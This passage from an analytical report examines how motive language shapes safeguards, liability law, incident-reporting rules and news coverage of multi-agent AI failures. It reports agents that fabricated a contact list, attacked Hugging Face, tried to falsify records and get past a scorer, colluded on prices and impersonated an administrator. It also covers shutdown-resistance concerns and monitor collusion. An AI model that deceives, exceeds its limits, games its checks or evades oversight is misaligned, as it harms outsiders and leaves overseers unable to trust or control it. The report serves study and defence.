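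One of the report's cases comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name in a shared folder. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

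An empty file could pass for evidence here because nothing recorded who had made it or from what source. That finding is useful, whereas asking which agent wanted to mislead the others would not have helped much. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling shared files with their origin. They also note that mixing models from different companies, a common suggestion for preventing shared errors, didn't prevent this one.

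Unclear task ownership can have similar effects. An agent that finds an unfinished task may duplicate work that another agent is already doing, or leave the task because another agent seems responsible. A missing stopping rule can even make agents look as if they want to survive. Suppose an operator shuts down a supervising agent, but the five sub-agents it started keep running. The program may never have told them to stop, though an observer might suspect them of resisting shutdown. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal on to every sub-agent and giving each a time limit. If the sub-agents worked around a signal that had reached them, the operator would have reason to consider whether they were resisting.

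Functional descriptions also help when the hostile intent comes from a human. Anderson's review includes a 2025 espionage campaign in which a hacking group used many Claude agents. Someone who examined each agent's goal separately could easily have missed the hackers' purpose, which became visible only when the goals were considered together.

However, safeguards that cover only permissions and software faults can miss harm that an agent causes through what it tells others. Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, mention a case in which GPT-4 deceived a person into helping it with a task meant only for humans. They divide security into four layers. The first, Core, covers how an agent runs and what it can access, but explicitly not why it acts. The others cover communication between agents, the formation of beliefs and goals,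 and compliance with laws and norms. They do not test whether defenders who use this framework prevent more incidents.

Reid and colleagues also rely on goals for part of their scheme, explaining one class of failures by agents' pursuit of divergent goals on behalf of different organisations. This is reasonable, since without those goals it would be hard to say why agents that follow their instructions drain a shared reservoir or keep prices high. It is also compatible with their statement that words such as "planning" and "colluding" describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying human-like understanding or intent.

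### Which safeguards does each description suggest?

The incidents and experiments described earlier included mutual sabotage, flooding and joint rule-breaking. The table compares the safeguards a defender would probably choose after asking what the agents are trying to achieve with the safeguards suggested by asking how the system is set up.

| Event | Safeguard suggested by the agents' goals | What it would miss | Safeguard suggested by the set-up | What it would miss |
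|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual sabotage | Separate workspaces, with an alert when one agent touches another's work | Users have given instructions that cannot all succeed | One owner for each resource, and a rule to stop and ask when work disappears | An agent that ignores the rule and finds another way to interfere |
| Flooding of a shared resource | A limit for each person or firm, however many agents they run | Many modest users who together exceed the capacity | A limit on total demand, and a longer wait after each refusal | Agents that find ways to exploit the limit |
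| Joint rule-breaking | Monitoring of results as well as messages, and no reward for a result obtained by breaking the rule | The reason so many agents act alike at once | Solvable tasks and fewer shared channels | Agents that find another channel or coordinate without one |

Separate workspaces work against mutual sabotage even if nobody understands the dispute, so they are a good emergency measure. But they would not have settled which programming language Anthropic's migration agents should use. A person has to decide that, and the functional description is the one that shows the decision has not been made.

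Reid and colleagues propose automatic limits that slow or pause the whole system when total use of a shared resource passes a threshold, which should be kept secret so that agents don't game it. The limits come from a functional description, but the secrecy makes sense only if agents may adapt. They also warn against relying on firms to restrain their agents, since a firm that does so will lose out to firms that don't. Whoever runs the shared system therefore has to enforce the limits.

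A firm may also have little reason to stop its agents from breaking rules together. Most failures harm the firm that runs the agents, but collusion on prices usually benefits it. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplaces to watch for matching price rises and suspend the agents involved. A marketplace could do this without showing that the agents meant to collude. But prices can also match because sellers have the same costs, so it might suspend agents that had done nothing wrong. Evidence about the agents' goals would help it decide which suspensions to lift.

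### Would calling it spite change the defence?

If an agent were spiteful in the strict sense, its attacks would continue even after the defender had settled who owns the files and bought more capacity. The defender would have to keep the agent away from its target or stop using the model. Both measures are disruptive, so the decision to take them should depend on a test for spite, not on how nasty the behaviour looks. As in the attack on Hugging Face, AISI's agents turned to outside targets when these seemed useful for their tasks, which is evidence against spite.

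Describing sabotage as "defensive" is more likely to suggest an easy remedy than saying only that each agent wanted to finish its task. If agents sabotage one another only because they expect an attack, giving them reliable information about what the others are doing should reduce the sabotage.

If tests supported describing AI models as loyal to each other, that description would change the choice of safeguard when one model monitors another. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family, because instances of one model may go wrong together in the same situation. That remedy is right if the problem is similarity. But if models protected other AI systems in general, as some explanations of the peer-preservation results imply, a monitor from another company might protect the agent too, so the defender would also need human reviewers or simple fixed rules.

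On the open internet, a defender often cannot run such tests. Reid and colleagues say that agents there may be unable to distinguish poor coordination from hostility, and recommend "zero trust", which means checking every request, whoever sends it. They cite a benchmark based on Werewolf, a party game in which hidden deceivers try to avoid detection. The deceiving agents won 70 per cent of games, although the game is roughly balanced between competent human players. A safeguard that relies on agents to judge one another's motives would therefore be weak. However, zero trust makes agents less useful, because they can do very little without a check.

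### Investigating propensities and training

Defenders can learn most from an incident when someone investigates both what the agents tended to do and where the tendency came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* reports a similar proposal from METR, which wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

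One part of such an investigation would cover the behaviour itself, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether instances colluded, and whether the agents tried to deceive people. METR puts "motives" in quotation marks when it asks what drove the behaviour. It also asks whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators can't learn that from an incident's logs, so they would have to run the model again in similar situations.

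In the other part, investigators would check whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. They would search the training data for similar episodes, and might also train a version of the model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. If training produced the tendency, repairing one test environment will not protect other systems that use the model.

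Training was outside the scope of the independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Redwood Research says that OpenAI did not pay for the work and that checking the claims in OpenAI's own report was also out of scope. METR's summary, reposted by beSpacific (2026), says the same of OpenAI's planned remedies, so outsiders could not check whether those remedies addressed the cause.

Full investigations may take weeks or months, so they will probably remain rare. Smaller failures could also be informative if companies recorded them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation and healthcare, where formal reporting systems collect extensive data on both near misses and accidents. Reid and colleagues say that the main databases of AI incidents include only harms that have become public, so the minor failures that companies find internally rarely appear in them. An agent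 that tries to open a file outside its task and is blocked by a locked folder causes no harm, but a record of what it tried next would help a defender decide whether to plan for an opponent or fix a faulty instruction.

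## How does motive language affect responsibility, law and public understanding?

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, many news stories said that AI agents had "gone rogue". In a report in The Korea Times, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that describing the AI as acting on its own shields the company from part of the blame. He pointed out that people had decided to turn off the safeguards.

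Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, complained in August that phrases such as "going rogue" make AI even harder to control. In the Fortune column *‘Going rogue’*, Ahmed (2026) adds that this language is convenient for AI companies, because people who think agents act on their own will hold nobody responsible. Ahmed borrows the AI researcher Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering", by which she means that the designer, the company that deploys a system, its client and the user can all say that nobody knows yet who is responsible.

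### Were the agents only following instructions?

Some critics also deny that the agents did anything their makers had ruled out. Cools said that OpenAI's system followed the instructions in its prompt, and Seth said that Anthropic's agents did exactly what people told them to. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, makes a similar claim about later incidents, in which OpenAI's agents got into Australian and US government databases after failing to collect data by ordinary means.

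This is only half true of the attack on Hugging Face. Cools was speaking before the detailed accounts appeared. Those accounts confirmed that OpenAI had switched off safeguards, but they also showed that OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the specified vulnerability. This doesn't help OpenAI much, because a company that turns off other safeguards and lets its agents run for days is at fault for relying on a written limit, just as it would be at fault for setting none. Critics can hold OpenAI responsible without denying that its agents went past a limit.

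James Lewis, a technology policy specialist at the Center for European Policy Analysis, proposes the headline "company accidentally miscodes AI tool", which he thinks would be duller than "rogue" but accurate. It names the company, but it also implies that somebody wrote a faulty line of code, so a reader would expect a bug fix to solve the problem. OpenAI traces the behaviour largely to what it rewarded in training.

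People can also stress the agents' independence without excusing anyone. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said in The Korea Times report that the AI did the hack "all by itself". He also compared the test to telling a student to do bad things, locking the door and leaving for the weekend. The student makes a plan and carries it out, but most people would still question the teacher's conduct.

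### Employers answer for employees who have motives

Suppose a delivery driver speeds because he wants to get home early, and hits a cyclist. His motive explains the accident, but the cyclist can usually still sue his employer. Similarly, saying that an agent pursued a goal does not necessarily excuse the company that built or deployed it.

An employer's liability can depend on what the employee was trying to do. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law that courts often follow, makes an exception for an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. For example, a driver who leaves his route to beat up a personal enemy is usually acting for himself. "Rogue" suggests this kind of employee and "spite" suggests a private quarrel, so either word could help a developer if a court applied the same rule to AI. Describing the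 agents' goal would instead hurt the developer's case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score on a test that OpenAI had given them, which looks much more like doing assigned work in a forbidden way.

This is only an analogy, because courts do not treat software as an employee. Even when a human employee acts entirely for himself, his employer may be liable for its own carelessness in hiring or supervising him. Cools's complaint about the safeguards is of this kind, and it doesn't depend on any motive attributed to the agents.

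### Do human-like descriptions shift blame?

If the critics are right, reading a human-like description of an AI system leads people to blame its developer less. Several experiments have tested this.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports an experiment with 122 students at the University of South Carolina. They read about a program called Dr. A.I. that gave dangerous health advice, after which many patients ended up in hospital. One version made the program the subject of the key sentences, as in "the AI did this", while the other described it as an instrument that somebody used. On a scale from 1 to 100, participants rated the company's responsibility at 70 on average, the program's at 49 and the patients' at 43, and these averages did not differ noticeably between the versions.

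Many ratings were at the ends or the middle of the scale, so the researchers also used a statistical model suited to such data. This model did find that participants held the company less responsible when the program was the subject of the sentence, and that those with little experience of AI held the program more responsible. The company's responsibility fell more among experienced participants, so experience protected them at most from blaming the program, although the researchers conclude that it protects readers from the wording.

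Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, used stronger human-like descriptions in an experiment with 163 people. One version of an AI that prioritised people for vaccines had a name, a height, a dog and a favourite film. Participants blamed this AI more than one without these details (an average of 3.0 against 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7). Their average blame for the company was slightly higher, not lower, with the human-like AI (6.0 against 5.6), though this difference could easily have been chance.

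In another of Joo's experiments, 101 people divided responsibility among five parties for a case in which an AI showed violent videos to a small child. When the AI was human-like, its share rose from 6 to 10 per cent and the company's fell from 29 to 23. But the shares had to add up to 100 per cent, so any increase for the AI had to reduce another party's share. Joo also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Neither change would be statistically significant under the more usual two-tailed test.

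In *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*, Mello et al. report a larger experiment in which they gave 430 people descriptions of an AI home assistant, some more human-like than others. More human-like descriptions increased blame on the assistant. Participants who held the assistant more responsible also held the company less responsible, with a strong correlation of −0.68. The correlation doesn't show that the description moved blame away from the company, because some people may think that machines are responsible for what they do and companies are not, whatever description they read.

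Research on customers points the other way. Across eight experiments, *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found that people were more forgiving of a company when an algorithm made a harmful error than when a person did. They were less forgiving when the algorithm was human-like. In Texas McCombs' *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan warns that companies that give a program a name and personality should expect a worse reaction when it fails.

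One possible explanation is that customers treat a human-like program as they would an employee, and hold the company responsible for what it does. Another is that the experiments measured different things, since a person can be angrier with a company and still give it a smaller share of the responsibility when asked to divide it. The evidence is fairly consistent that human-like descriptions increase blame on the AI, but it is unsettled whether they reduce blame on the company.

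People also assign blame based on what an AI system does. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about 160 people to rate blame from 0 to 100 in a story where an AI hacked bank accounts. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, participants gave the user 87 and the AI 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they gave the AI 74 and the user 50. So a reporter who writes that agents chose to attack Hugging Face may shift blame towards the agents just by accurately reporting who chose the means.

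In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. Participants judged the developer an important cause and assigned less responsibility to the user than before, but no less to the AI. Mentioning the developer may therefore affect how readers assign responsibility more than avoiding an active verb for the AI does.

None of these experiments used the word "rogue" or described a group of agents. A closer test would have each person read one of three accounts of the Hugging Face attack, written in terms of motives, goals, or only triggers and effects. Half the readers of each account would also learn that OpenAI had switched off safeguards. Everyone would then rate the responsibility of OpenAI and of the agents separately, without having to divide a fixed total. If the critics are right, the account with motives should lower OpenAI's rating. If it does so only for readers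 who weren't told about the safeguards, the problem is mostly that the account omitted this information.

### When the law requires a state of mind

Many crimes require a state of mind as well as an act. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. To charge anyone over the attack on Hugging Face, a prosecutor would need to find a person who intended it, and the published accounts don't describe one.

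*How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical case in an ordinary household. A user lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents, and together they route the traffic through neighbours' networks, including a defence contractor's. The user only tapped "Yes", no developer planned the route, and nobody can establish which agent approved it, so everyone might escape liability if it depended on intention alone.

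In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose to avoid this problem with objective standards, which courts already apply to people and companies. One standard presumes that actors intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions. Another requires reasonable care, and a third, strict liability, makes someone pay for harm even if they were careful. The duties would fall on the people and organisations that build and use AI systems. Ayres and Balkin argue that a company should not face a lower standard because it used a program instead of a person.

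Under US defamation law, a public figure who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. If a company's chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a senator, the senator may be unable to show that anyone had either state of mind. Under an objective standard, the senator could instead try to show that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent such statements.

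The proposal doesn't depend on a system's state of mind, so it would work even if Ayres and Balkin were wrong that AI systems lack intentions. But evidence about an agent's goals would still be useful in court, because foreseeability depends on what the developer knew. If OpenAI had seen its models probe their surroundings whenever a task was impossible, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack. Attributing a goal to an agent can therefore weaken its developer's legal defence.

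Balkin argued in 2015 that the key question for the law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. *How to Count AIs* agrees that humans must answer for their agents but argues that this will not be enough, since agents make many decisions that no person reviews. It recommends that the law give agents incentives of their own, because a competent agent, conscious or not, will avoid an act if the penalty would set back its goal. The paper proposes companies that humans own and AI agents run, so that a fine would reduce the money and computing power the agents need to pursue their goals.

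Legal penalties could work only if they make agents obey rather than hide violations. In OpenAI's test, the prospect of failing led many agents to try to get past the scorer. A company run by agents would last longer than a single test, which might give the agents more reason to comply, but a court would also need to detect violations reliably.

State of mind also matters in competition law. US antitrust law forbids firms from agreeing on prices but generally lets each firm decide independently to match the others' prices. In Anthropic's pricing game, some agents agreed on minimum prices through a private channel, which would be illegal for human sellers. The agents that matched prices without such a channel might have done nothing illegal. An investigator would need the messages between the agents to tell these cases apart, and would learn little by asking whether the agents were greedy.

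### What counts as an incident?

Companies that develop advanced AI models increasingly have to report serious incidents, and definitions of such incidents differ in how much they depend on an agent's purpose.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: death or injury after unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, occurs when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't apply to a test designed to elicit this behaviour.

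The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it would probably have to qualify as deception. Agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, but the examiner they were trying to mislead did not exist. Lawyers could argue about whether this was deception "against" OpenAI, and whether a hacking test counts as a test designed to elicit deception. The AISI agent that invented people to pressure a software maintainer deceived an outsider, so that deception alone would not qualify.

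California's definition of catastrophic risk also includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Theft normally requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property. The Act does not explain how to apply that requirement to a model, so an investigator would probably have to infer a goal from what the model did with the property.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 relied less on the idea of purpose. It counted a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request, as an incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Act was then amended to follow California's law more closely, so California's wording is probably the better guide to what New York will require from January 2027.

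The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, uses the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition lists outcomes and does not include deception. The code lists deception, power-seeking and collusion between models separately, as tendencies companies should consider when they assess risks in advance.

| Definition | What must have happened | What an investigator would have to show |
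|---|---|---|
| California, loss of control | Death or bodily injury | The developer lost control of the model, and this caused the death or injury |
| California, deception | A model misled its developer; no injury is needed | The deception served to subvert controls or monitoring, materially increased catastrophic risk, and did not occur in a test designed to elicit it |
| New York, June 2025 version | A model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request | What the user requested, what the model did, and why this is evidence of a greater risk of critical harm |
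| European Union | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | The model led to the outcome directly or indirectly |

Definitions based on outcomes are easier to apply, but they often apply too late to prevent harm. A law that covers near misses has to specify which behaviour counts as a warning sign, and the same act can be a warning sign or a routine error. For example, an agent that deletes a log may be hiding something or freeing disk space. The word "deceptive" in SB 53 excludes routine errors, but the law doesn't define the word.

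An investigator could give the word "deception" a testable meaning without claiming anything about what the agent feels. The investigator would show that the agent's context contained accurate information, that the agent produced a false record anyway, and that it stopped doing so in repeated runs when nobody would read the record. The last step separates deception from a mistake, and it requires access to the model. Regulators who use the word therefore need the power to have incidents rerun, or they will often have to rely on the developer's own tests.

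### Advice to reporters

In September 2026, the Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". It told them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), an advice column by Anika Collier Navaroli in Columbia Journalism Review, supports this warning and suggests that reporters consult experts instead of borrowing companies' language.

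Navaroli compares the Hugging Face attack to a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi because the password needed only a surname and a room number. She writes that nobody would say the child had escaped containment, since the child just had good pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation". This is a good argument against the word "rogue", but it depends on the child wanting something. It works because people can accept that the child had a goal and still blame the hotel for a weak password.

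The Associated Press's advice to name the builder fits the experiment in which the developer's presence changed people's judgments. Its rule against "want" is harder to follow, because reporters would struggle to explain the attack on Hugging Face without mentioning what the agents were trying to achieve or what they took to be true. Reporters can avoid the forbidden words by describing what the agents wrote, for instance "many agents wrote that a scorer would check how they had found the answer." Readers can then judge how far to trust the agents' text.

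The problem may also be less common than it seems from the headlines. According to Digital Journal, Iowa State University researchers found that news writers rarely use strongly human-like language about AI. Words such as "needs" often describe only a requirement, as in "the system needs more data". This finding may not hold for coverage of attacks, where an active agent makes a better story.

### When dry wording hides an event

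Removing motives can also make a serious event sound minor. In *Agentive linguistic framing*, the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky gave people one of two accounts of a restaurant fire. Some read that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle", others that "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin. The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more, although the facts were the same. An official report that "an unauthorised access event occurred" could reduce blame in the same way, because it mentions neither the agents nor the company.

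Higgins's essay shows how an argument against the word "rogue" can play down an incident. He quotes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's systems turned to hacking techniques when they struggled to gather data from websites. He also quotes a company spokesperson who called most of the activity routine research, a description as convenient for OpenAI as "rogue" is. He then writes that the activity is a long way from malicious hacking. It may not have been malicious, but the database owners still had to deal with intruders.

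Higgins has a stronger case when he criticises an OpenAI post about its agents sending data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". The post also disclosed 53 cases in which images that people had uploaded ended up on such services. OpenAI could have written, just as briefly, "OpenAI gave its agents access to users' images, and the agents posted some of them elsewhere", which includes both the company's decision and the agents' act.

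Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) rejects the word "rogue" but treats the incidents as serious. It describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. One of them created an account whose name looked the same as an administrator's but had a Cyrillic "е" in place of the Latin letter. Readers can tell from this detail that the account could pass for the administrator's, even though nobody knows why the agents made it. A report that "accounts with similar names were created" would also be accurate, but few readers would guess from it that an AI agent had impersonated a person.
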